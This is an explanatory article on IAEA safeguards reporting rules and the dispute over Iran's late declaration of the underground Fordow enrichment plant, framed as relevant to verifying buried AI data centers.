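# Declared and undeclared underground enrichment sites: the Fordow dispute and what it means for buried data centers

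## What must a state tell the IAEA about an enrichment plant, and when?

Fordow is a uranium enrichment plant that Iran built inside a mountain near Qom. Iran did not tell the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, about the plant until September 2009. Western governments took the late notice and the underground location as signs of a hidden weapons site. Iran replied that it had met its reporting duties and had built underground because other states were threatening to bomb it. The dispute also matters for AI, because an international agreement to limit advanced AI would have to cover data centers, which states can also build underground.

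Judging the two sides of the Fordow dispute requires knowing what a state must tell the IAEA, about which buildings, and by what date. These duties exist because of what an enrichment plant can produce.

### What a centrifuge plant does

Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235 (U-235), the isotope that sustains the chain reaction in most reactors and in uranium bombs. Enrichment raises the share of U-235. In a centrifuge plant, operators feed a uranium gas, uranium hexafluoride, into tall cylinders that spin at high speed. The heavier molecules drift towards the wall, which leaves the gas nearer the axis very slightly richer in U-235. Operators pipe that gas to the next machine. Because each centrifuge achieves so little, engineers connect them in groups called cascades. Iran's early cascades had 164 machines each.

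The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for power reactors or for weapons. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, while weapons typically use about 90%. To reach the higher level, an operator can run the product through the cascades again or rearrange the pipes so that the gas passes through more stages. The IAEA classifies enriched uranium as low-enriched below 20% and highly enriched (HEU) at 20% or above. Its safeguards glossary (IAEA, 2022) sets the "significant quantity" for HEU at 25 kg of U-235, roughly the amount at which nobody can rule out a bomb. The agency estimates that a state with everything else ready would need one to three weeks to turn pure HEU compounds into metal weapon parts, or three to twelve months if it started from low-enriched uranium.

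Engineers measure an enrichment plant's output in separative work units (SWU), which express how much isotope separation it does, whatever the product. Each stream of uranium has a value per kilogram, V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x/(1 − x)), where x is the fraction of U-235. The separative work is the total value of the product and the waste minus the total value of the feed. With natural uranium as feed and waste at 0.3% U-235, a kilogram of 3.5% reactor fuel takes about 4.3 SWU and a kilogram of 90% uranium about 193. One significant quantity at 90% therefore takes about 5,400 SWU. Fueling a large power reactor takes something like 100,000 SWU a year, so a plant that can do this could instead make material for many bombs. A plant sized to make material for only one or two bombs a year is far too small to fuel such a reactor.

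Most of the enrichment work also comes early. On the same assumptions, and if the operator recycles the leftover gas from the later steps, enriching uranium to 3.5% takes about 72% of the work needed to reach 90%. Enriching it to 20% takes about 92% of that work, and to 60% about 98%. A stock of legitimate fuel therefore gives a state a long head start, which is why the IAEA wants to know about the plant as well as the uranium in it.

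### From declaration to inspection

Iran belongs to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons as a state without nuclear weapons, and every such state must let the IAEA check all its nuclear material under a safeguards agreement with the agency. Iran's agreement took effect on 15 May 1974 and appears in the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (1974). Safeguards are meant to detect in good time any diversion of a significant quantity of nuclear material from peaceful use, and to deter diversion through the risk of early detection.

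The state first reports the nuclear material it holds, and the IAEA builds an inventory from that report. The state also supplies design information for each facility. This covers the plant's general character, purpose, nominal capacity and location, the layout of the main equipment, the route that nuclear material takes through the plant, and the operator's accounting procedures. The state submits this information on the IAEA's *Design Information Questionnaire*, which inspectors later use as a checklist. If Iran considers any of this information especially sensitive, it can keep the papers in the country and let the agency study them there.

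Inspectors then visit the plant, with at least a week's notice, to check it against the state's description. The agency calls this design information verification (DIV). At an enrichment plant, the pipework deserves particular attention because the connections between cascades determine how far the operator can enrich. The agency has the right to carry out DIV throughout the life of the facility. In the IAEA's *Statement by the Legal Adviser* (2009), the adviser told the Board of Governors, the member states that oversee the agency's work, that this right does not depend on the stage of construction or the presence of nuclear material.

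The agency next uses the design to set up its accounting for the material. It divides the plant into areas where it can measure everything that enters and leaves, and picks the "strategic points" that inspectors may visit on routine inspections. The state reports each month's changes in stock within thirty days of the month's end. From time to time the operator counts and measures everything on hand, inspectors check the result with their own measurements, and the agency compares it with the books. The difference between the measured stock and the books is called "material unaccounted for". Between visits, seals and cameras help the agency maintain "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken record of where the material is. Inspectors also swab surfaces, and laboratories can measure the enrichment of single particles from the swabs. An operator who has secretly made HEU will struggle to remove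 every trace.

Centrifuge halls are hard to inspect because owners guard the design of the machines, and spreading that knowledge would help other states towards weapons. According to the IAEA glossary, the agency uses short-notice inspections inside the cascade area at plants with a declared enrichment level of 5% or less. Inspectors look round, measure radiation, take swabs and check seals. The visits are meant to reveal enrichment beyond the declared level without exposing more of the technology than necessary.

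### The two versions of Code 3.1

Article 42 of Iran's safeguards agreement requires only that the state provide design information "as early as possible" before nuclear material enters a new facility. The exact deadline belongs in the Subsidiary Arrangements, a companion document of detailed procedures that Iran and the IAEA can change by mutual consent without amending the agreement. The relevant clause, Code 3.1, has had two versions, and the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) summarizes both.

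| | Original Code 3.1 | Modified Code 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Event that sets the deadline | First arrival of nuclear material | Decision to build, or to authorise building, whichever is earlier |
| Design information due | Normally at least 180 days before the material arrives | As soon as the state decides, with fuller details as design, construction and commissioning proceed |
| Iran's acceptance | In its arrangements from 1976 to 26 February 2003 | Accepted on 26 February 2003; Iran announced a return to the old rule in 2007 and stopped applying the new one again in 2021 |
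| Plant decided on in year 0, first uranium in year 5 | Reportable about four and a half years after the decision | Reportable in year 0 |

In the last row's example, the original rule lets the government dig, pour concrete and install most of the machines before it has to tell the IAEA anything. If it drops the project in year four, it never has to. Suppose foreign satellite images reveal the site in year three. Under the original rule, the discovery is little evidence of whether the government plans to declare the plant, because a builder who means to declare on time would have behaved the same way so far as one who never means to. Under the modified rule, the government has already committed a violation by not reporting the site. The IAEA's definition of an "undeclared facility" also depends on the duty to report, since it includes plants under construction only if the state was already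 required to report them.

This weakness became clear after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors with special powers from the UN Security Council found a large clandestine weapons programme in Iraq. Some of its big plants were well advanced but had not yet received nuclear material, so Iraq had been under no firm obligation to report them. The agency's staff also complained that six months before start-up, finished work already hides much of a plant's design. In a parliamentary statement in November 1992, the British government attributed the Board's review of safeguards, including its acceptance of early design information, to "the discoveries in Iraq" (Hansard, 1992).

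The Board made that decision in February 1992. The IAEA's *Strengthening of the Safeguards System* (1992) records that the Board endorsed a series of reports: notice of the state's programme for new facilities, design information as the design develops, a completed questionnaire at least 180 days before construction starts, and another on the plant as built at least 180 days before the first nuclear material arrives. The Board thus kept the old 180-day deadline, but it now applied to the last report rather than the first notice. Each state had to agree to amend its own Subsidiary Arrangements before the change bound it, and Iran did not agree for eleven years.

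Iran accepted the modified code after the exposure of Natanz, a site in central Iran. In August 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed that the government was building a large underground nuclear facility there, and the next month the IAEA's Director General asked Iran's vice president whether the reports were true. The Director General's visit, first planned for October, took place on 21 and 22 February 2003. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003) reports that Iran declared two plants to him there for the first time: a pilot plant, with over 100 of about 1,000 planned centrifuge casings in place, and a commercial plant for more than 50,000 centrifuges. Iran confirmed its acceptance of the code in a letter four days after the visit.

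The original rule had allowed most of this. Iran did not expect to install centrifuges in the commercial plant until early 2005, so its design information was not yet due, although the halls were already under construction. Iran may have missed the deadline for the pilot plant, which it planned to start in June 2003. If the first tests used uranium, the design information was due in about December 2002. The agency did not pursue the point. The reporting failures it listed in June 2003 concerned uranium that Iran had imported in 1991 and the places where Iran had stored and processed it.

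### What the Additional Protocol adds

Early notice helps only with plants that a state is willing to report. Under the safeguards agreement alone, routine inspections cover only the strategic points of declared facilities. Iraq exploited this limit at its Tuwaitha research center, where inspectors regularly visited three declared facilities while scientists did undeclared work in other buildings there. The agency can request a "special inspection" elsewhere, but it must first consult the state and obtain its agreement to the extra access. If they disagree, the dispute goes to the Board or to arbitration, and in urgent cases the Board can call on the state to act at once.

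The Additional Protocol, whose model text the Board approved in 1997, expands what a state must report and where inspectors may go. A state that brings one into force must report on matters that the basic agreement leaves out, including uranium mines, fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. Inspectors can make "complementary access" visits to check for undeclared material or to resolve doubts about the state's declarations. They normally give 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site for an inspection or DIV. The state may shield commercial secrets and sensitive technology, provided that inspectors can still resolve the question that prompted the visit.

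A workshop in Tehran, the Kalaye Electric Company, illustrates the difference. Iran admitted in February 2003 that it had made centrifuge components there. A components workshop is not a nuclear facility under the safeguards agreement, so Iran had not been obliged to declare it, as the IAEA acknowledged at the time. Iran at first refused to let inspectors visit or take swabs, arguing that only an Additional Protocol would make these compulsory. It let inspectors into part of the building in March and all of it in May, but in June it was still considering whether to allow swabs.

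Iran signed an Additional Protocol on 18 December 2003, according to the IAEA (2004), but has never brought it into force. It applied the protocol voluntarily until February 2006, and again under the 2015 nuclear deal until February 2021. The IAEA maintains that without the protocol it cannot give credible assurance that Iran has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. This gap is serious because design information verification (DIV) can establish that a declared plant matches its drawings, but cannot reveal an undeclared plant elsewhere.

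### Depth in the agreement, and the halls at Natanz

Whether a state must report a facility depends on the facility's purpose and contents. Article 98 of Iran's safeguards agreement lists reactors, conversion plants, fabrication plants, reprocessing plants, isotope separation plants (including enrichment plants), separate storage facilities, and any other place that customarily uses more than a small threshold amount of nuclear material. No article mentions depth, burial or protection against attack, so a state need not ask permission to dig or explain why it did.

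A few provisions bear indirectly on whether a plant is underground. Design information must include the plant's geographic location and general layout, so an honest declaration would show that the plant was buried. When the agency decides how intensively to inspect, it may consider how accessible the material is and how far the design makes verification easier. It could therefore take tunnels into account, but only for their effect on the inspectors' work. The ceiling on routine inspection does not depend on the plant's setting. For a plant handling uranium enriched above 5%, the ceiling is 30 person-days a year multiplied by the square root of the quantity of material, weighted for enrichment, and is never less than 450 person-days a year.

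The IAEA glossary, which has no legal force, also gives examples of concealment: tampering with cameras and seals, falsifying records, borrowing material from another plant during an inspection, substituting dummies and obstructing inspectors' access. The examples do not include burial. This omission does not imply approval, since the drafters were writing rules for tracking material and had no reason to rule on military engineering. But a government that objects to a plant's depth must base its objection on something other than the safeguards agreement.

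Natanz shows how the rules work below ground. Iran built the commercial plant's production halls underground, and in 2004 it strengthened the roof with reinforced concrete and covered it with about 22 metres of earth. Inspectors had already begun ordinary work at the site, visiting three times between March and early June 2003 to verify design information and to take swabs at the pilot plant, which is above ground. PBS (2003) reported that some of that year's samples contained particles of highly enriched uranium, which Iran blamed on imported equipment that had arrived contaminated.

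Eight years later, the IAEA (2011) listed the underground plant at Natanz in a quarterly report as a declared facility under safeguards. The agency knew from Iran's design information that one hall was to hold eight units of 18 cascades each, and it reported that there were 53 cascades on 20 February 2011. It still lacked detailed design information for the second hall. The agency did criticize Iran in the report, but for continuing to enrich uranium after the Security Council had told it to stop. Inspections at Natanz continued until Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and a year later the agency had still not regained access to the plant.

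## How did Fordow come to light, and how late was the declaration?

In a letter dated 21 September 2009, Iran told the IAEA that it was building another enrichment plant. Inspectors had by then been visiting Natanz for more than six years. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2009), Iran wrote that it had decided to build a pilot plant to enrich uranium to at most 5%, that the infrastructure was ready and that construction was under way. It cited its "sovereign right" to protect sensitive nuclear facilities, including by passive defence, its term for burial, dispersal and other protection that uses no weapons.

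The letter gave so little detail that American officials had to work out which site Iran meant. In the U.S. government's talking points for that week, *Public Points for Qom Disclosure*, they claimed only to have "reason to believe" it was a tunnel complex near Qom, on a Revolutionary Guards base. They had been watching the complex for years and were about to expose it. According to the government's *Q&A on the Qom Enrichment Facility*, American leaders had asked that summer for a finished intelligence briefing by the third week of September, which was when Iran's letter arrived.

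On 23 September President Obama told President Medvedev of Russia about the plant. The next day American, British and French intelligence officers briefed the IAEA in Vienna. On 25 September, at a summit in Pittsburgh, Obama, President Sarkozy of France and Prime Minister Brown of Britain announced that Iran had spent several years building a covert enrichment plant. In his remarks, which the White House published in *Obama, Sarkozy, and Brown on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009), Obama mentioned Iran's letter but stressed that it had come years after construction began. The IAEA wrote to Iran the same day to ask for full design information and for access as soon as possible.

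Iran wrote to the agency about the plant before the Western briefing on 24 September, and the order of events became part of the argument. The agency's own reports date the letter to 21 September, and American officials knew of it before they briefed the agency. In Iran Watch's *Statement on Fardoo Nuclear Facility* (2009), an unnamed Iranian "political source" complained on 2 October that the three leaders had accused Iran of hiding a plant it had already declared. Iran Watch's *IAEA Director General and Iranian Officials Discuss Enrichment Plant Visit* (2009), a notice from the following week, conflicts with the agency's reports by dating the declaration to 24 September.

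On 4 October, while the Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, was in Tehran, Iran agreed to give the agency access. It sent a preliminary design questionnaire with a letter dated 18 October. Inspectors carried out their first design information verification on 26 and 27 October, five weeks after Iran's first letter.

### Inside the plant

The IAEA reported the results on 16 November. Iran had let the inspectors into every area, where they photographed the cascade piping and took swabs. They confirmed that Iran was building the plant to hold 16 cascades with about 3,000 centrifuges in total. Iran had not yet brought in any centrifuges. Workers had installed the mounting pads, the main pipes, the electrical cabinets and the cold traps, which collect uranium gas by freezing it, but had not connected the pipes and equipment. The agency judged that construction was at an advanced stage, and Iran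 expected to start the plant in 2011.

The plant matched its design information, but Iran had supplied that information only eight days before the visit, late in construction. The match therefore showed that Iran had described the building accurately, but could not show what Iran had originally meant to build, or when. The agency asked for the original engineering drawings and for interviews with the project manager and the designers. In February 2010, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2010), Iran had still not responded to its requests for design documents and for access to the companies involved.

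The inspectors' visit cast doubt on the Iranian political source's claim of 2 October that nobody had yet brought machinery or equipment to the site. On 26 October the inspectors saw tanks, traps and pipework there. American intelligence also had indications that Iran was installing centrifuge infrastructure earlier in 2009. The source may have been careless or badly informed, but the statement was Iran's most detailed public account at the time.

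Swabs from two tanks at Fordow contained a few particles of depleted uranium, similar to particles from Natanz. Iran said it had brought the tanks from Natanz, and it had already told the agency in October that some of the equipment came from there, so the particles are poor evidence of secret enrichment at Fordow.

The size of the cascades was more puzzling. Crail, in *IAEA Rebukes Iran Over Secret Facility*, calculated that they would average about 190 centrifuges each, compared with 164 at Natanz. A diplomat familiar with the investigation told him that Iranian officials said they had changed the number to fit the available space, and that this proved the tunnel had not originally been designed for enrichment.

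### Iran's dates and the satellite images

Iran gave two different dates for the start of construction within a month. On 2 October the political source put it at "around one year ago", or about October 2008. In a letter of 28 October, the day after the inspectors finished, Iran moved the start back by at least nine months. Iran said the government had set up "contingency centers" for various organisations because of growing threats of military attack. According to the letter, the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran (AEOI), the civilian body that runs the nuclear programme, asked for one and received Fordow in the second half of 2007, and construction of the enrichment plant "then started". In December Iran added that the site had originally been an area for general-purpose shelters.

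The IAEA had bought commercial satellite images that showed construction at the site between 2002 and 2004, and again from 2006 onwards. The earlier work is compatible with Iran's account that others had built the center before the AEOI took it over.

The later work is harder to reconcile with it. In *New Satellite Image Further Narrows Fordow Construction Start Date*, Brannan (2009) compared two images for the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group. He could see no construction activity in the image from 10 June 2006, but the one from 17 June 2007 showed building materials and what looked like a cement store near the tunnel entrances. He inferred from the quantity of materials that work had begun at least several weeks before the second image, and so before the second half of 2007. But an image can date building work without revealing its purpose, so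 the military could in principle have been enlarging a shelter in June and handed it over in July. Brannan could not see inside, but he thought the work was very likely for the enrichment plant.

Several IAEA member states, which the agency did not name, alleged that design work on the plant had begun in 2006. They had also given the agency a detailed description of the plant, which was consistent with what the inspectors saw. They clearly had good information about the layout, but they may have known less about the year, since a spy can steal an accurate drawing long after it was made.

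The months in dispute mattered because Iran announced on 29 March 2007 that it was returning to the original Code 3.1. A decision to build in 2006 would have come when even Iran accepted that it had to report new plants at once. At a press briefing on 25 September, a senior American official asserted that construction had begun before March 2007. Global Issues' *New Doubt Cast on U.S. Claim Qom Plant is Illicit* (2009) points out that the officials at the briefing refused to give any specific information to support this.

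### The documents from the Tehran archive

In early 2018 Israeli agents took a large collection of nuclear files from a warehouse in Tehran, which led to a very different account of the plant's origin. Albright, Pabian and Stricker (2019) analysed the material about Fordow in *The Fordow Enrichment Plant, aka Al Ghadir*, again for the Institute for Science and International Security. They concluded that Iran had started the site as early as 2002 to make weapon-grade uranium. They argued that the site, code-named Al Ghadir, belonged to the Amad Plan, a military nuclear weapons programme that Iran scaled back in 2003.

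The analysts' best evidence is that a photograph and drawings in the archive match the physical site. The photograph shows support buildings at a site called Al Ghadir. By comparing it with satellite images, the analysts identified the site as Fordow and dated the photograph to 2004 or earlier. The drawings of the tunnels, which include a hall 250 metres long and 13 metres wide, match the entrances visible from above. A table from 2002 scheduled an enrichment plant for completion in March 2004 and recorded no progress on it yet.

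Other documents concern the plant's purpose. Under an undated draft agreement, the AEOI was to give the Defence Ministry the task of enriching uranium from 3% to over 90%. A layout showed 18 cascades in groups of twelve, four and two. Albright and colleagues estimated that each cascade had about 168 machines, or 3,024 in total, and thought that the shrinking groups could be successive steps towards weapon-grade uranium. The plant that Iran declared in 2009 had 16 cascades, and the missing two could have been for the last step. Another document put the planned output at 45 kg of weapon-grade uranium hexafluoride a year. That contains about 30 kg of uranium, which Albright and colleagues considered enough for one or two weapons.

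If the layout is genuine, it also refutes Iran's argument about cascade size. It would mean engineers were already working out how to fit cascades into this tunnel in the early 2000s, so an awkward fit in 2009 would not show that Iran had dug the tunnel for another purpose.

The analysts could check the photograph and the tunnel drawings against images that did not come from Israel. For the output figure, and for the dates of the drawings and the draft agreement, they relied on Israeli officials who briefed Albright. Israel has an interest in the conclusion, and it controlled what outsiders saw. The archive also changed the view of the Institute for Science and International Security, which in September 2009 had thought that the early tunnelling might be unrelated to enrichment.

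Iran rejects the entire archive. Its foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, dismissed Israel's first presentation of it as "old allegations" that the IAEA had already dealt with, according to Linn (2018) in *Iran mocks Israeli prime minister as 'boy who cried wolf'*. Iran also called the story of the raid "laughably absurd", according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says notion of Mossad raiding Tehran warehouse 'laughably absurd'*. When the IAEA later asked to visit other sites, partly because of the documents, Iran refused and called the intelligence "fabricated", according to Ynetnews' *Iran says IAEA case for inspecting sites based on fake Israeli intel*. Iran International (2025) reported that the head of the AEOI, Mohammad Eslami, was still calling Israel's dossier a fake in August 2025. In these statements, Iran offered no alternative explanation of the Fordow photograph or the tunnel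 drawings.

The evidence that Iran first intended the site for enrichment seems fairly strong, given the match with the tunnels and the independent images of digging in 2002–2004. Albright and colleagues also argue, with weaker evidence, that Iran was still building a weapon-grade plant in 2009. The archive contains nothing about the site after 2003, so they rely on inspectors' suspicions that the IAEA never published. By their account, workers at the time of the first visit were removing all the cascade piping from one of two halls and cutting away rock to enlarge the area where uranium would enter the cascades. Iran told the inspectors that it had forgotten to paint the ceiling and needed bigger ovens for heating the uranium. Some inspectors suspected that it was hurriedly removing a weapon-grade layout.

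There are reasons to be cautious about this story. The IAEA's report of the visit mentions no dismantling. Albright and colleagues place a second visit two weeks after the first, but in its report of 16 November the agency scheduled the next one for the end of the month. They also disclose that an unnamed government has obtained a drawing, supposedly from 2007, of cascades for low-enriched uranium at Fordow. They suggest that Iran may have drawn it as a cover story, or kept two designs. Either is possible, but one could dismiss almost any innocent document on the same grounds.

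Iran's account and the archive are also partly compatible. The military could have started an enrichment plant in 2002 and handed the unfinished site to the AEOI in 2007. Iran would then have told the truth about the transfer but not about when the project began.

### The length of the delay

The table shows the time between the start of work, as dated by each account, and the letter of 21 September 2009. Where an account gives only a year or half-year, the range allows for a start at any time in that period.

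| Account | Start of work | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian political source, 2 October 2009 | Construction from about October 2008 | About 12 months |
| Iran's letter, 28 October 2009 | Construction from the second half of 2007 | 21 to 27 months |
| Brannan's satellite analysis | Construction from between June 2006 and June 2007 | 27 to 39 months |
| Member states' allegation to the IAEA | Design work from 2006 | 33 to 45 months |
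| Albright and colleagues, from the archive | Construction from 2002 | 81 to 93 months |

The delays would be somewhat longer if counted from the decision to build, as the modified Code 3.1 requires. The delay in the last row should be shorter, because Iran accepted the modified code only on 26 February 2003. Counting from that day gives a delay of about six years and seven months.

Iran's letter was early under the original code. Iran planned to start the plant in 2011, so design information would have been due between July 2010 and July 2011, some nine to 21 months after the letter. The letter would have been late under that code only if uranium had been scheduled to arrive at Fordow before 20 March 2010, and the IAEA found in mid-February 2010 that the plant still had no centrifuges. Whether the delay was unlawful therefore depends on which version of the code bound Iran.

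### When foreign governments found the site

Published accounts date the discovery anywhere from 2006 to 2009, partly because the tunnel was noticed before its purpose was known. Ghosh reported in the TIME article *CIA Knew About Iran's Secret Nuclear Plant Long Before Disclosure* that the CIA noticed unusual activity at the mountain in 2006, when Iran moved an anti-aircraft battery there. The CIA's director, Leon Panetta, told him that the agency became highly confident about the site's nuclear purpose only in 2009.

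In Albright and colleagues' account, Western governments could not agree on the site's purpose and classed it as an "enigma". In late 2007 one government saw work in satellite images that made it suspect a nuclear use, and another then gathered more information, probably from a human source. Early in 2009 the allies learned that Iran was installing centrifuge infrastructure, which settled the question of the site's purpose for them.

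The human source may have been Alireza Akbari, a former Iranian deputy defence minister whom Iran executed in January 2023. The Irish Times' *Executed British mole was key to eliminating any doubts that Iran pursued* (2023), first published by the New York Times, reported that Akbari had told British intelligence about Fordow and that Britain passed the information to Israel in April 2008. Until then, Western agencies had thought the site was a military storage facility. The account relies largely on unnamed officials. Britain has never confirmed that Akbari worked for it, and his family denies that he was a spy.

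On 25 September, in the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009), an American official claimed that the United States had had information about a covert centrifuge plant "from the very beginning" and had merely waited for construction to progress. That fits badly with the descriptions of the site as an enigma and a military store. His reason for waiting is more convincing. At an early stage the tunnels could have served many purposes, and Iran could have claimed an innocent one. A reporter pointed out that, because the United States had waited, the world now had to deal with a nearly complete plant.

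### Did discovery prompt the declaration?

At the same briefing, an official told reporters that Iran had learned its secret was out. The plant was therefore no longer useful as a secret site, and Washington had expected Iran to declare it in self-defence. He confirmed that the United States knew of Iran's discovery before 21 September, but would not explain how it knew, and said only that Iran had found out "fairly recently".

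Other American documents from that day make weaker claims about why Iran wrote the letter. The talking points suggest only that it "may have been prompted by Iranian fears" of exposure. In a section of the Q&A drafted by the intelligence agencies, the answer to why Iran had revealed the plant is "We do not know." The three statements are compatible, since the United States could have known that Iran had discovered the leak without knowing why Iran wrote the letter. But in that case the claim that the discovery prompted the letter was an inference, and Washington has published no evidence that Iran had discovered the leak.

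The timing does support it. By its own later account, Iran had kept quiet about the plant for at least 21 months, and it sent its letter in the week when three governments were preparing to expose it. A short, vague letter was also enough for Iran to claim that it had declared the plant voluntarily, which it promptly did.

Sceptics at the time proposed another reason. Iran was due to meet six powers in Geneva on 1 October, and Global Issues' *U.S. Story on Iran Nuke Facility Doesn't Add Up* (2009) suggested that it had always meant to reveal Fordow when that would help its diplomacy. On this view, Iran knew that satellites were watching and kept the letter vague to find out how much the Americans knew. Global Issues' *NIE Reveals Qom Facility Followed 2007 Bush Threats* (2009) added that Iran probably feared an American attack much less in 2009 than in early 2007, and so had less reason for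 secrecy.

A second letter gives this reading some support. On 22 September, the day after it wrote about Fordow, Iran sent the IAEA preliminary design information for a planned power reactor at Darkhovin. The agency had been asking for this information since December 2007. Iran had already announced the reactor publicly, so fear of exposure cannot explain that filing, and in both letters Iran cited a wish to cooperate. Iran may have been clearing up overdue paperwork before the talks, or it may equally have wanted a forced disclosure of Fordow to look routine.

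Fear of exposure still seems the likelier main reason, because the declaration came so close to the Western briefing. It is unclear how Iran could have learned of the leak. It arrested Akbari in 2008 on suspicion of spying for Britain but released him. According to the Irish Times, it identified him as the source on Fordow only after his final return to Iran in 2019. It is also impossible to test what Iran would have done if the plant had stayed secret, because even the earliest deadline under the original code was still more than nine months away.

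## Did the late declaration break Iran's obligations?

Iran probably broke a reporting rule, though a narrower one than its accusers implied. On the better reading, it had to tell the IAEA about Fordow as soon as it decided to build the plant. That deadline appeared only in the Subsidiary Arrangements, and six months before the declaration, the IAEA's lawyer doubted that missing it would violate the safeguards agreement itself. Iran was also building the plant despite a Security Council order to stop all enrichment work, and declaring it earlier would not have satisfied that order.

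### Iran's case for the original code

On 24 March 2007 the Security Council imposed further sanctions on Iran over its enrichment programme. According to World Nuclear News' *Iran defiant as UN imposes further sanctions*, government spokesman Gholamhossein Elham announced on state television the next day that the cabinet had responded by suspending part of its arrangements with the IAEA. In a formal letter of 29 March, quoted in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2007), Iran wrote that it had "suspended" the modified Code 3.1, which it had "accepted in 2003, but not yet ratified by the parliament". It would "revert" to the 1976 version, with its 180-day deadline.

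Iran acted on this position openly. In April 2007 it kept inspectors away from a heavy-water reactor under construction at Arak, arguing that the old code gave them no reason to check the design so long before any nuclear material was due. It restated its view on 4 September 2009, 17 days before it wrote about Fordow. In *Comunicación, fechada el 4 de septiembre de 2009* (2009), Iran's ambassador wrote that Iran had accepted the modified code after ElBaradei appealed to its president in 2003, but that parliament had since suspended that code and Iran still applied the 1976 version.

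If the 1976 version applied, Iran declared Fordow months before it had to. On that basis, Iran presented its September letter as a gesture of cooperation rather than a legal duty, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009).

Iran can fairly argue that it never hid its decision to drop the rule that would have required it to report the new plant at once. But the timing reflects less well on Iran. By its own account, its civilian nuclear body, the AEOI, received the Fordow site in the second half of 2007, within nine months of dropping the rule.

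### The IAEA's reply

The IAEA asked Iran on 30 March 2007 to reconsider. It cited Article 39 of the safeguards agreement, under which the Subsidiary Arrangements can be changed only if Iran and the IAEA both agree. The agreement also contains no procedure for suspending the arrangements. On this view, the modified code still bound Iran after its March 2007 announcement.

In November 2009 the IAEA applied this argument to Fordow. It concluded that even if Iran decided to build the site when it said it did, its failure to notify the agency until September 2009 was "inconsistent with its obligations under the Subsidiary Arrangements". This let the agency reach a legal conclusion without settling the disputed construction history.

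The IAEA has the stronger case. Iran's argument about ratification is weak because the safeguards agreement lets the government and the IAEA change the arrangements without a vote in parliament. Iran had accepted the new code in writing and had supplied design information for the Arak reactor under it. International law does not generally let a state escape a commitment by citing its own domestic procedures. Iran's use of the word "suspended" also implies that the rule had been in force.

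The construction date matters mainly to Iran's defence, which fails even under Iran's reading of its obligations if the decision to build dates from 2006. Iran met its obligations only if it could drop the code unilaterally and decided to build after doing so.

### The Legal Adviser's statement

In March 2009 the IAEA's Legal Adviser, Johan Rautenbach, told the Board how the agency's staff legally classified Iran's conduct. The Board did not yet know about Fordow, so he was answering a question about the reactors at Arak and Darkhovin. The same reporting rules covered all three sites.

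Rautenbach started from the phrase "as early as possible" in Article 42 of the safeguards agreement. The modified code had turned this phrase into a precise deadline, which Iran could not cancel on its own. He concluded that Iran was acting inconsistently with the Subsidiary Arrangements by ignoring the deadline.

However, he found it "difficult to conclude" that a state following the old 180-day rule was, by that fact alone, in breach of the safeguards agreement "as such". Article 42 is broadly worded, and the old rule had counted as complying with it for some 22 years before the Board's decision in 1992. He added that many other states had no duty like the one in the modified code. More than 60 had simplified arrangements, based on an older standard text, for states with very little nuclear material. Another 27 members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had no safeguards agreement in force.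 Obama therefore overstated how widely this rule applied when he accused Iran in September 2009 of breaking "rules that all nations must follow".

Rautenbach was stricter about access. He noted that Code 3.1 sets only the deadline for handing over a design and does not limit the inspectors' right to verify it under Article 48. By keeping inspectors out of Arak, he argued, Iran was acting inconsistently with the agreement itself and making it harder for the agency to ensure that nobody built in a route for diverting material. On his analysis, shutting inspectors out of a known building site is more serious than reporting a site late. Iran did not commit the more serious offence at Fordow, because it let inspectors in five weeks after its first letter.

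Rautenbach's reasoning about late notice leaves one objection unaddressed. Article 42 leaves the time limits for new facilities to the Subsidiary Arrangements, so a state that misses its agreed limit arguably breaks the article too. His comparison with other states also helps Iran less than it seems to, because Iran had accepted the modified code and those states never had. The historical argument is stronger, because if both sides agreed in 1976 that 180 days was early enough, it is hard to argue that the same treaty wording required earlier notice in 2009.

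Rautenbach also did not think that every breach obliged the Board to act. Article XII.C of the IAEA's founding Statute provides for the Board to report "non-compliance" to the Security Council and the General Assembly, but he advised that the term has only its ordinary meaning there and does not compel the Board to do anything. Under Article 19 of Iran's agreement, the Board may report Iran if it finds that the agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has gone to weapons. Before deciding what to do, the Board must consider how much assurance inspections already provide and give Iran every reasonable chance to reassure it.

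Fordow fell well short of that standard in 2009. In November, the agency reported that it could still verify that Iran had not diverted its declared material, and Iran had told inspectors that Fordow contained no nuclear material.

### How each side argued the law

Writing in Global Issues, the journalist Gareth Porter used Rautenbach's statement to argue that Iran had a legal case. He quoted the passage about the difficulty of finding a breach of the agreement "as such". He also argued that the safeguards agreement forbids a state to modify the arrangements alone but does not mention withdrawal, which he thought was what Iran had done. He cited the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which he read as allowing a state to withdraw from one provision if the provision is separable from the rest, was not essential to the other side's consent, and can be dropped without making the remaining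 duties unjust.

This argument overstates what those three conditions do. Under the Convention, they determine only whether a state that has a separate, valid ground for leaving a treaty may leave just part of it. Porter also suggested that Rautenbach appeared to accept that Iran met the conditions, but Rautenbach never mentioned the Convention or withdrawal. He expressly rejected unilateral suspension, which is what Iran called its action.

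Christopher Ford, a lawyer and former American non-proliferation official, took the opposite side. Ford (2009), in *More Iranian Safeguards Violations*, called the late notice a "safeguards violation" and the delayed information on Darkhovin a second one. He stressed that under Article XII.C the Board "shall" report non-compliance. He also read the article as making non-compliance a factual question for inspectors, which would leave the Board no discretion. He conceded that the Security Council would learn little new from a report, but thought the agency should follow its own Statute.

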